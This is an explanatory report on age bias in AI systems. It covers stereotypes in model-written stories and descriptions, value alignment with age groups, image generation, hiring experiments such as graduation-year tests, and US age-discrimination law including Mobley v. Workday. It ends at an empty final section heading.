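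Claude Opus 5.5 estimated most of the neutral characters' ages, and its estimates could reflect stereotypes. If Claude assumes that anyone learning a new skill is young, the default age will look lower than it is. However, about a quarter of the neutral stories stated an age, and the median in those was also 30.

The ambiguous wording of the requests is a bigger weakness. A story "for an older adult" could mean a story about an older person or one an older person would enjoy reading. The study also used only one request format, in English. About 30 of Llama's stories contained long repetitive passages. The model used to measure similarity belongs to the same family as Gemini, which may have affected the first measure but not the second.

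### Who helps whom in the stories

Younger characters gave the main character substantial help in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while older characters did so in 30% of the stories about younger adults. Some of this difference is expected, since most of the people a 72-year-old meets are younger. The rarity of help from people of a similar age is stronger evidence of a stereotype. They helped in only 8% of the older-adult stories, and in none of GPT-5's, but in 26% to 32% of each model's younger-adult stories.

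A character who receives help may still solve the main problem, so Sojib and colleagues also checked who solved it in each story. Older main characters did so in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Stories written from the same request tend to be alike, so the researchers grouped the three stories from each request in their test. This made the test less likely to find a significant difference than if it had treated all 396 stories as unrelated.

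The overall figures hide a large difference between the models. The table shows how often the main character solved the problem.

| Model | Younger adult | No age given | Older adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 76% | 33% |

Almost the whole gap comes from Llama 3.1, whose older characters solved their own problems about half as often as its younger ones. Gemini and GPT-5 show essentially no gap. Llama 3.1 is the oldest of the three, so newer models may have improved, but a comparison of three models from three companies cannot establish that.

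The researchers also read some of the stories closely and found cases where help turned into control. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". In another, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer to protect its owner. These are examples of benevolent ageism, since other characters and appliances treat older people kindly while taking decisions away from them. The researchers did not report how many stories were like this, so they could be typical or rare.

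The characters also wanted different things. Older people in the stories often used technology to stay independent, for instance to read labels or remember pills, while younger people used it to learn programming or start something new. Loneliness usually followed the death of a husband, wife or friend for older characters, and a move to a new place for younger ones. Each of these plots is believable, but repetition makes them a stereotype, because someone who read many such stories would rarely meet an older person who starts something new out of curiosity.

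The stories did not show older characters as incapable, though. In one story, an automated delivery system fails and an older employee uses his experience to work around it, saying, "The sensors are down, but the roads aren't." Sojib and colleagues found that the older characters were not necessarily resistant to change, unlike what researchers had found in an earlier model.

### From negative answers to kind ones

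Early research on age bias in language software mostly looked for negative language. Díaz and colleagues, for example, studied sentiment analysis tools in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018). These tools score how positive or negative a text is, which helps companies sort customer reviews. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as an example of tools associating age with negative feelings. A tool with this bias might give a lower score to "an old waiter brought the soup" than to "a young waiter brought the soup", though neither sentence expresses an opinion.

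Dewan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, on 824 questions that did not contain enough information to answer. In one, a 28-year-old and a 62-year-old meet for drinks and complain about their day, and the question is who works in tech. The correct response is that nobody can tell. GPT-3.5 answered that the 28-year-old did and added, with no basis in the question, that the 62-year-old worked in human resources.

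About half of the answers (411) relied on an age stereotype. The most common kinds were:

- **Technology:** 175 answers made assumptions about older people's skill with it or attitude to it.
- **Memory:** 104 assumed that older people were forgetful.
- **Change:** 73 assumed that older people disliked or resisted it.
- **Work:** 56 made assumptions about people's jobs.

None of GPT-3.5's 56 answers about work portrayed older people negatively, and many gave them senior positions such as lawyer or project manager. But in all 14 questions about poor hearing or mobility, the model assumed that the older person had the problem. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a record of which stereotypes an early chatbot had learned.

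*AI ageism and its consequence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, cited by Sojib and colleagues) found less hostile ageism in language models than in people, but about as much benevolent ageism. In the same study, ageist statements may have had a stronger influence on people's attitudes when they were attributed to an AI. This may be because people expect a machine to be impartial. If so, a kind but patronising reply could do more harm from a chatbot than from a neighbour, and readers would be less likely to object to it than to an insult.

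In *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, Hong and Choi (2026) asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek chat model to "Describe the personality of a [AGE]-year-old person", for ages 10 to 90 in steps of ten. They scored the sentences for warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. Both AI models described people of 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people. Americans rated "elderly people" the same way in the surveys by Cuddy and colleagues.

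GPT-4o described people over 60 as "accepting" and "tolerant", but also as "cautious" and "vulnerable". DeepSeek used fewer warm terms and more that suggested low sociability, such as "quiet". Both described older people as having fewer ambitions and goals. Hong and Choi suggest that training data or later tuning could explain the differences between the models, but did not test either explanation.

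The request gives the model only an age, which encourages it to generalise. A model might describe a particular 70-year-old differently after reading that person's application or medical history. The study also compares descriptions of different ages with one another, not with real people's personalities, so it cannot show how inaccurate the descriptions are.

In *Double standards of generative AI chatbots*, Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) interviewed five popular chatbots about people who use digital technology. Their answers avoided sexist stereotypes but not ageist ones. The researchers think that designers, trainers and users may be less sensitive to ageism, or that the training data may contain more of it.

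The chatbots also described their own uses differently for different ages. According to a summary on the blog of the journal Big Data & Society (2026), they offered younger users "tips" and creative exploration, and older users "assistance", simplification and health advice. Some older users do want those things, but a 70-year-old who wants help writing a song may get advice about large print instead. These results come from interviews with only five chatbots, so they show that the pattern exists but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

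Models can also stereotype how older people speak. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), researchers told models to reply as an old person talking to a young one, and some replies patronised the young person by calling them "honey", "kid" or "my dear". The researchers picked these examples from the scenarios where adding the two people's ages and other traits changed the reply most, so they are not typical.

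These studies suggest a shift from negative answers to kind ones, but nobody has measured it directly. The studies used different models, questions and definitions of bias, so someone would have to put the same questions to old and new models to find out how much has changed. Sentiment scores are more clearly a poor test for ageism now, since a description of an older person as gentle and vulnerable could get a high score.

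### Whose opinions do models match?

A model could favour younger people without stereotyping anyone, by giving the answers younger people would give. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six early models, including GPT-3.5, questions from the World Values Survey on 13 subjects, such as religion, security and happiness. They compared the models' answers with the average answers of six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in each country.

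For each subject, they ranked the age groups by how close each group's answers were to the model's, with 1 for the closest. They then fitted a straight line to the ranks. If the youngest group is closest and each older group is further away, the ranks run from 1 to 6 and the slope is 1. If the order is reversed, the slope is −1. A positive slope means the model's answers are closer to those of younger people.

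In the United States, the models' answers were generally closer to those of younger people. The same was true in China on most subjects, though not on happiness and well-being. The pattern was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria. One reason for the lean toward younger people could be that they write more of the online text that models learn from, but the study did not examine the training data.

Ranking the distances can make small differences look important. Suppose a model's answers are at a distance of 5.01 from the youngest group's, 5.02 from the next group's, and so on up to 5.06 for the oldest. The slope is 1, the highest possible, although the model's answers are almost equally far from every group's. This is a concern here because Liu and colleagues found that some of the models' answers were far from every age group's.

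The researchers also tried telling ChatGPT to answer as someone of a particular age and country. On 8 of the 13 subjects, this brought its answers no closer to those of that age group. It worked better for a question on how often people get news from the radio, where ChatGPT correctly gave higher figures for older people. But a model that learns that older people prefer the radio may respond as if every 70-year-old does, when a significant share also use social media for news.

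More recent work suggests that models consistently give more benevolent answers than people of all ages do. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models with people's answers to several large surveys, including the World Values Survey. For example, the models chose socially desirable options more often. This bias is a general lean towards kind or respectable answers, which is different from benevolent ageism. It was moderate on average and tended to be larger in bigger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, training to follow instructions increased it.

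A lean toward socially acceptable answers could change which age group a model seems to match. If younger people give the more acceptable answer to a question about equality, a model that always prefers such answers will seem to match them on that question, but it may seem to match older people on a question about obeying the law. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to current models. To find out which age group current models are closest to, researchers would need to repeat the comparison by age with those models and report the distances as well as the ranks.

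### AI-generated images of older people

Research on AI-generated pictures of older people is less developed than research on text. For *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (2025), Martens, Virgin and colleagues used DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, to make 164 images in late 2022 and another 164 from the same 31 prompts in September 2023. The prompts included "old man", "lively old woman", "frail older adult" and "dementia". Ten evaluators recorded the apparent gender, race, social class and emotion of the people in the pictures.

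The images changed very little in a year. White people appeared about five times as often as people of other races in both sets, although the average count of Asian people rose from 20 to 31. Most people looked middle class. Men outnumbered women by about 1.2 to 1, a smaller imbalance than in the prompts, which used 2.4 times as many male terms as female ones.

The researchers write in the paper's discussion section that the images showed negative emotions more often than positive or neutral ones, but their own tests found no significant difference between the three in either year. Even a clear excess of sad faces would have been hard to interpret, because some prompts named illnesses and the researchers generated no pictures of young people for comparison. Their statistics also compare the evaluators' counts, so they partly measure how much the ten evaluators agreed about the same pictures.

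Martens and colleagues take the lack of change as a sign that the technology is not learning to show older people in a more positive or varied way. But they used DALL-E 2 both times, and a released model does not change as society does unless its developer retrains or adjusts it. Comparing successive models would be a better test of progress. DALL-E 2 is no longer available, and newer generators may produce quite different pictures.

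Nearly all of the prompts also specified old age or a condition linked to it, so the study could not measure how often older people appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Image generators learn from collections that contain mostly faces of people aged 20 to 39, which suggests that older people may rarely appear in such cases. Researchers could check this in the same way as with the stories, by requesting pictures of "a person using online banking" and estimating the ages of the people shown.

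## Do AI hiring tools disadvantage older applicants?

Language models often favour younger applicants when they compare people who differ in graduation year but not in qualifications. The size of this preference varies widely between models. In other tests, models favoured older people, but in some of these the older applicants also had more experience, or the researchers asked for an opinion instead of a hiring decision. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-purpose models judging invented applicants. Commercial hiring systems, including the one at issue in the US court case Mobley v. Workday, may behave differently.

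### Where age can enter

AI can affect hiring at several points, starting with who sees the job advertisement. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested how GPT-4o labels the relevance of advertisements to search queries. For queries about recruiting waiters, GPT-4o gave one label nine times out of ten when the query mentioned young adults, and a different label all ten times when it mentioned middle-aged or older adults. For engineering jobs, age made no difference to the mix of labels, and the paper describes its age findings as "less stable". A platform that relied on such labels could still show some vacancies to fewer older people, and those who missed them would have no way of knowing.

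AI can also write the job advertisement. For *Over 45 and looking for a job?* (2026), the law professor Blackham told ChatGPT that she was a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked what age group to employ. ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 30 and 30 to 45. It then offered to draft an advertisement, and the draft included the phrases "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective". When Blackham repeated the test some months later, ChatGPT suggested "30s–50s".

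Two runs with different answers are too few to show what ChatGPT usually recommends, and the question's wording encouraged an age range. The advertisement is more worrying, because many employers would ask for a draft without mentioning age. In the experiment by Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, stereotyped wording discouraged older people from applying, but its phrases were different from ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's wording could have a larger or smaller effect.

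After people apply, a model may rank their résumés, the step researchers have studied most. Some employers also use AI to score interviews. Some systems that recognise speech or read facial expressions make errors on older people, and these errors could lower an applicant's score even if the scoring model has no age bias.

Disadvantages at separate hiring steps multiply. If older people were 20% less likely than younger people to get through each of four steps, they would be 41% as likely to get through all of them (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A test of résumé ranking alone would measure only the 20% disadvantage at that step.

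### Changing only the graduation year

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona's *Monocultural Biases* (2026) is the closest thing to a correspondence study of age in language models. They used data on real vacancies and careers to invent job openings in 76 occupations that usually need a degree. For each opening, a model had to choose which of two applicants to interview. Each profile gave a name, job title, degree, university, graduation year and list of skills.

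The researchers then changed only the name and graduation year of one applicant. The graduation year suggested an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58, and the name suggested a Black or white man or woman. The researchers ran each version 20 times, putting the altered applicant first in half of the runs because models can favour whichever applicant appears first. This produced 121,600 choices per model.

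All ten models tested, which anyone can download and which were released in 2025 or later, chose the applicant less often when the graduation year suggested an older person. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. If a model picks the applicant whose graduation year was changed about half the time overall, a gap of 12.7 points means it picks older applicants roughly 44% of the time and younger ones 56%, so older applicants get a little over a fifth fewer interviews. In the largest US experiment with human employers, applicants aged about 50 got 18% fewer callbacks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither.

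Bone and colleagues also tested an earlier version of each model, before its developer had tuned it to follow instructions. On average, tuning lowered the rate at which models chose older applicants by 3.6 points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points, while Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1 improved slightly, so tuning can create or remove a bias against older people. For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could test versions saved partway through tuning. They found that the age gap grew during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from sample answers.

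The same tuning made the models better at picking suitable applicants. Applicants' fit for the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before tuning and 16.5% after. Race, gender and age together explained only 1.6% after tuning. A well-qualified 55-year-old would therefore usually beat a poorly matched 30-year-old, and age would matter most between similarly qualified applicants.

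The design has a weakness that could exaggerate the age penalty. One published example is a senior project engineer who graduated in 1999. If the graduation year changes to 2022, the same person seems to have reached that position in four years. A model might rate the younger version higher because of the faster rise rather than the age. The example profiles also show no dated work history, so an older applicant gets no credit for decades of experience. Early correspondence studies had a similar problem, though correcting it made little difference overall to how human employers responded. Repeating the test with full work histories would show whether it also makes little difference to how models respond.

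The oldest applicants in this test were 58, so it did not directly measure how people over 65 fare. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for yes-or-no decisions about people, sometimes stating their age. Both models answered yes more often for 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds than for 65-year-olds, with the strongest preference for 25-year-olds. These are older models, and the requests did not test résumé ranking, but the result suggests that the penalty may grow after 45.

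### What if many employers use similar models?

If one human employer rejects an applicant because of age, another may not. But applying elsewhere helps less if many employers rely on models with the same bias. To measure this, Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

Before tuning, 5.6% of applicants were in this position. After tuning, 17.3% were, including 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Most of the overall increase occurred because the tuned models' assessments of who was qualified matched more often, which is what employers want. But the older and younger applicants had the same qualifications, so the difference between their rates reflects the graduation year.

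The calculation assumes that the models decide alone and that every employer compares just two people. Real employers also set their own criteria and write their own instructions, which should make their decisions less alike. None of the ten models is a leading commercial one. The exclusion rates are better read as a warning about shared models than as a forecast for the labour market.

### When older applicants score higher

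An experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues seems to show AI favoring older applicants. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Each résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills. Most requests also named the applicant, using 16 women's and 16 men's names that the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

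When the applicant had a woman's name, the model made her 1.6 years younger on average than a man applying for the same job, with a graduation date 1.3 years later and 0.9 fewer years of experience. The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100.

Scores rose with the applicant's age. The correlation was 0.27, so age accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. After adjusting for occupation and name, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, which would put a 60-year-old 1.2 points ahead of a 30-year-old. Scores rose 0.04 points a year faster for men than for women. Older men scored highest, although young women scored higher than young men. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they could change who makes a shortlist if most applicants have similar scores.

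The experiment does not isolate age, because GPT-4o mini chose the ages and wrote experience to match. A cardiologist of 58 would normally have practised for much longer than one of 33, so the higher score could reflect experience. The same model also wrote and scored the résumés, so it may have given older candidates higher scores because their résumés fit its own picture of a good older candidate. The result suggests that any penalty for age was too small to cancel the benefit of a long career. A 58-year-old who is changing careers and has only two years of relevant experience would not have that benefit, so any such penalty could still lower their score.

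A fairer test of age would take one finished résumé, change only the date of birth and score both versions.

### Opinions about older workers

The lean towards older workers that *BiasLab* found in nine of ten models is weaker than it sounds. Across 12 languages, the study scored each model's response to its two opposite claims from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The lean is half the difference between the two scores:

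lean = (score for the older-worker claim − score for the younger-worker claim) / 2

| Model | "Younger workers benefit organisations more" | "Older workers benefit organisations more" | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | +0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | +0.25 |
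| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Of the ten models, only LLaMA 4 Maverick agreed that older workers are better, and Gemini 3 Flash was almost neutral. The other eight rejected both that claim and the one about younger workers, and seven of them leaned towards older workers only because they rejected the claim about younger workers more firmly. The paper describes most of the models as weakly endorsing the claim about older workers, but its scoring formula reverses the sign of those answers, so the positive figures it reports mean disagreement. The table undoes that reversal.

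Rejecting both claims is sensible, since neither is true of workers in general, but a model that rejects them may still favour one age group when choosing between applicants. Models from the Qwen, GLM and Mistral families leaned towards older workers in BiasLab, while other models from the same developers chose younger applicants in the graduation-year test. The versions differed, so these results don't prove that one model does both. Even so, an employer should not rely on a model's stated views about older workers when deciding whether to let it rank applicants.

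### Older names for senior jobs

In some tests, whether a model favours older or younger people depends on the job. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, used 117 American first names that people associate with someone under 30, such as Cayden, or over 45, such as Donald. They gave six models pairs of candidates of the same race and gender, stated that the two had identical qualifications, and asked which was better for a given job, across 30 occupations.

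All six models mostly chose older-sounding names for jobs where the typical worker is over 45, such as chief executive. Five mostly chose younger-sounding names for jobs where the typical worker is under 30, such as waiter, but a small version of DeepSeek-R1 preferred older-sounding names for those jobs too. When asked why it recommended Donald over Hunter as chief executive, Gemma said the name Donald "conveys a sense of reliability and professionalism".

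The models seem to respond to the impression a name gives. When the researchers grouped names by the real average age of the people who have them, the link between names and jobs weakened.

This pattern could hurt older people even if it helps as many as it harms. Someone who loses a long-held job at 60 may look for less demanding work in a shop or café, where an older-sounding name would count against them. However, the models had almost no information besides the names, and they had to choose someone. A name may matter much less alongside a full résumé.

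### Why do the results differ?

Whether experience rises with age may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives these scores to three applicants:

| Age | Years of experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 70 |
| 60 | 5 | 66 |
| 60 | 35 | 74 |

If a hiring model adds 8 points for an older applicant's extra experience and subtracts 4 for age, a study that gives older applicants more experience would correctly report that the model favours them by 4 points. A study that holds experience constant would also be correct in reporting a 4-point penalty, because the model undervalues older applicants even when their experience puts them first.

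An employer can reasonably prefer someone with more relevant experience, but that doesn't explain why an older applicant would score lower than a younger one with the same experience. *PopResume* (2026) provides about 60,800 résumés for separating score gaps that come from job-related qualifications from those that come from demographic proxies. This approach suits age particularly well because age and experience are closely linked.

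Bias also depends on the model version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured names associated with white people by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured names associated with Black people, by up to 3 points. Results from 2023 or 2024 may therefore not apply to the models employers use now, which may even favour a different group.

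Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so their study can't show whether age bias has also changed. Neither can *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which covered 29 models and 177 occupations. In that study, tuned models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled applicants 6% less often. Tuning had made all three effects larger. The disability result, and the age result from Bone and colleagues, show that newer models still disadvantage some groups that human employers have discriminated against, although the race and gender results alone could suggest otherwise.

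Developers may have paid more attention to race and gender than to other traits. Wang and colleagues found that the safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data discussed the treatment of disabled people less often than that of women or racial minorities, but they did not count examples about age. The data is public, so researchers could count these examples. Because Olmo 3's age gap grew during fine-tuning, they could then test whether adding more would narrow it.

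The same model can also show different amounts of bias toward the same applicants depending on the question. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries and recommend jobs for matched résumés that differed in gender and ethnicity. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, but the recommended jobs differed only slightly. A test of job recommendations alone would have missed most of the bias. Age bias could vary in the same way, so a model that ranks a 60-year-old fairly might still suggest a lower salary than it would for a matched younger applicant.

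Stating an age outright creates a different problem, because some scenarios only make sense at certain ages. In an early study from 2023, Anthropic had a model make yes-or-no decisions about people aged 20 to 100. The model is long out of date, but the scenarios still show how hard it is to change age and nothing else. One has a 100-year-old with "great potential" talking to a military recruiter, and others concern a high school senior or a retiree. Enlistment law would rule out the 100-year-old, so counting that rejection as ageism would make the results misleading. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reused prompts with this age range but left age out. Using graduation dates between 1990 and 2026 avoids the absurd cases, but it leaves out the oldest applicants.

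### Does removing graduation dates help?

In Bone and colleagues' experiment, omitting the graduation year would remove the penalty, because nothing else in the profile changed with age. Real résumés contain other clues to age, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's results show that a first name alone can affect a model's choice.

Evidence on ethnicity also suggests that removing the obvious fields from a résumé is not enough to prevent bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested four models on anonymised résumés that were identical except for one line listing the languages the applicant spoke. Although none of the jobs explicitly required a language, all four models most often preferred the résumé with the language associated with Chinese applicants. An old computer program in a skills list might similarly act as a proxy for age.

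An employer could give the model a capped total, such as "more than 10 years of relevant experience", instead of removing every date and losing the applicant's experience as well. This would treat a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old alike if both had passed the cap, but the 60-year-old would get no credit for the additional years.

Applicants can also leave out their graduation year. Many of the real résumés that Neumark and colleagues collected did so, so its absence should not stand out. This protects the applicant only if the employer's form does not require the date.

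### Can an instruction make a model fair?

The evidence is mixed on whether an employer can reduce age bias by telling the model to ignore age, and it comes mostly from studies of other traits. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which fairness instructions reduced GPT-4's bias against disabled applicants, and another in which they hid a bias without removing it. In a third study, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer and the job.

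Age bias may be especially hard to address through instructions. A model can follow an instruction not to mention age and still prefer recent graduates, because a recent degree looks like a qualification. An employer would have to run the same résumés with and without the instruction, using its own job descriptions, to find out whether the instruction changed the ranking or only the explanation.

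### Can human reviewers correct the bias?

Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. BiasLab cites research in which people making hiring decisions copied a biased system's preferences up to 90% of the time. That research concerned race and gender, but Blackham warns of automation bias, the same general tendency to trust automated results even when they are wrong.

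Human reviewers may share the software's bias. Blackham cites a 2025 survey by the Australian HR Institute in which 18% of human resources professionals said they were not open to hiring people aged 65 and over "at all". A reviewer with that view is unlikely to correct the software when it ranks a 66-year-old too low.

The way an employer organises human review also affects whether anyone notices older applicants who were wrongly rejected. If software cuts 200 applications to 20 and a recruiter reads only those 20, nobody checks the 180 rejections, which would include most of those applicants. The recruiter could instead judge a random sample of all 200 applications before seeing the software's scores. The scores would then not influence the recruiter's judgement, and comparing the two would identify some of the people the software had missed.

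## What does the law say about age bias in automated hiring?

US federal law forbids employers to reject applicants for being too old, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Courts disagree about whether it also covers unintentional bias against older applicants in hiring software, which is the kind of bias a model is likely to learn from training data. The best-known case on this question, Mobley v. Workday, began in 2023, and no court has yet found Workday's software biased.

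### What US age discrimination law prohibits

The main federal law is the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. It protects people aged 40 and over, and applies to employers with at least 20 employees.

The Act covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of their age. The person suing must show that the employer would have decided differently if not for their age. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms older people, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2005 that the Act lets people sue over disparate impact.

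A company that tells its software to reject everyone born before 1970 is intentionally discriminating. If the company instead buys a model that has learned to give low scores to early graduation years, it may exclude older people without anyone intending it or even knowing. In a 1993 case, the Supreme Court held that a factor correlated with age, such as long service, is not the same as age, although an employer that deliberately used it as a stand-in for age could still be liable. A disparate impact claim is therefore usually the better fit for bias that a model has learned through proxies.

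To win a disparate-impact case, applicants must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for the protected group. The employer can still defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than the defence in race and sex cases, where the employer must show business necessity. In the 2005 case, a city had given proportionally larger raises to junior police officers, who were mostly younger, to match pay in nearby cities. The Supreme Court found this reasonable, and the older officers lost.

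It is less clear how this defence applies to a machine-learning model. An employer has a good argument if the model favours recent experience with software that the job requires, but a much weaker one if the model marks down early graduation years because past managers rejected older applicants. An employer that cannot find out what the model relied on may struggle to show that the factor was reasonable.

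### Can job applicants sue over disparate impact?

Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a job that required at least three years of experience and "no more than 7 years". The company hired a 29-year-old. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Kleber could not bring a disparate-impact claim because he was an applicant, not an employee.

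The court relied on the difference between two neighbouring provisions of the Act. The provision on intentional discrimination forbids employers "to fail or refuse to hire" someone because of age. The provision on disparate impact concerns how an employer classifies "his employees" and refers to a person's "status as an employee". Kleber argued that the second provision also protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities, but the court read those words as referring to employees. It also noted that Congress added "applicants for employment" to the matching provision on race and sex in 1972, but never to the one on age.

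The Eleventh Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the Workday case in March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the Act, and Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. She also agreed with the longstanding view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act.

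The Seventh Circuit's reading of the words is plausible but has an odd result. An employee who lost an internal move because of a seven-year cap could challenge the cap, but an outsider excluded by the same cap could not. The reading also removes the claim for outside applicants at the hiring stage, where correspondence studies provide the strongest evidence of discrimination.

For now, an applicant's rights depend partly on location. The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the Eleventh Circuit's binds those in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Lin's ruling does not bind other judges. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately because an appeal would not materially speed up the end of the case.

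### Can workers over 50 be a separate group?

Appeals courts also disagree about which ages to compare. The example below, with invented numbers, shows why this matters.

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 40–49 | 150 | 36 | 24% |
| 50 and over | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| All aged 40 and over | 200 | 40 | 20% |

If a hiring system selects people in their forties at a high rate and people over 50 at a low rate, the two can offset each other, so that comparing everyone over 40 with everyone under 40 shows no difference. The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits accept only this comparison, according to K&L Gates' *Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees*.

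In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit disagreed with other federal appeals courts and allowed a claim on behalf of employees aged 50 and over. Epstein Becker Green's *50 really is the new 40* quotes the court's reasoning that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act "prohibits disparate impact based on age, not forty-and-older identity".

Hiring discrimination tends to be more severe at 65 than at 50, and software that disadvantaged only people over 60 could easily pass a test that grouped them with people of 42. If subgroup claims are allowed, people could try cutoffs of 50, 52, 55 and so on until one produced a large gap by chance. Courts can require a good reason for the cutoff or stronger statistical evidence, which seems better than refusing all subgroup claims.

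### EEOC v. iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach online. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in total. According to HR Dive, one woman applied with her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection. About a day later, she sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

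The company denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, or about $1,800 for each rejected applicant if split equally. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called it the agency's first AI hiring discrimination case. But Seyfarth, a law firm, points out that the complaint alleged only that the software asked for dates of birth and applied fixed age limits. It therefore did not allege that a model had learned bias from data. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

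### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been rejected every time. He alleges in a lawsuit that Workday's AI screening discriminates by age, race and disability. Other applicants have since joined the case.

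| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Mobley sues Workday |
| January 2024 | The court dismisses the first complaint but lets him amend it |
| July 2024 | The court allows claims against Workday as an agent of employers |
| May 2025 | The court provisionally approves a group claim for applicants aged 40 and over |
| March 2026 | The court rules that applicants can sue over disparate impact |
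| June 2026 | The court allows claims under California law |
| July 2026 | The court refuses an immediate appeal |
| November 2026 | Workday asks the court to break up the group |
| March 2027 | Hearing on that request |

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a case in the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was a software vendor and not an employer. Judge Rita Lin noted that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. If employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged, then Workday could be their agent. By contrast, she wrote, a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort people by age.

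Lin's main concern was that exempting vendors could leave nobody liable for discrimination. She imagined a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. However, she dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate.

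At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, and some of them are weak evidence of age bias. For instance, he said he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The speed suggests that a computer made the decision, but it could have followed a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a licence.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Judge Lin of the Northern District of California provisionally allowed a collective action that applicants aged 40 and over could join by opting in. It covers applications since September 2020 that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending the applicant. The standard of proof was low, and the only direct consequence was that potential members would be notified of the case. Lin called the software's effect on people over 40 the critical issue, but she did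 not decide it.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the June 2026 ruling lets applicants who live outside California use the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. These applicants can also hold Workday directly liable for its own conduct, without first showing that one of its customers broke the law.

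### Workday's position

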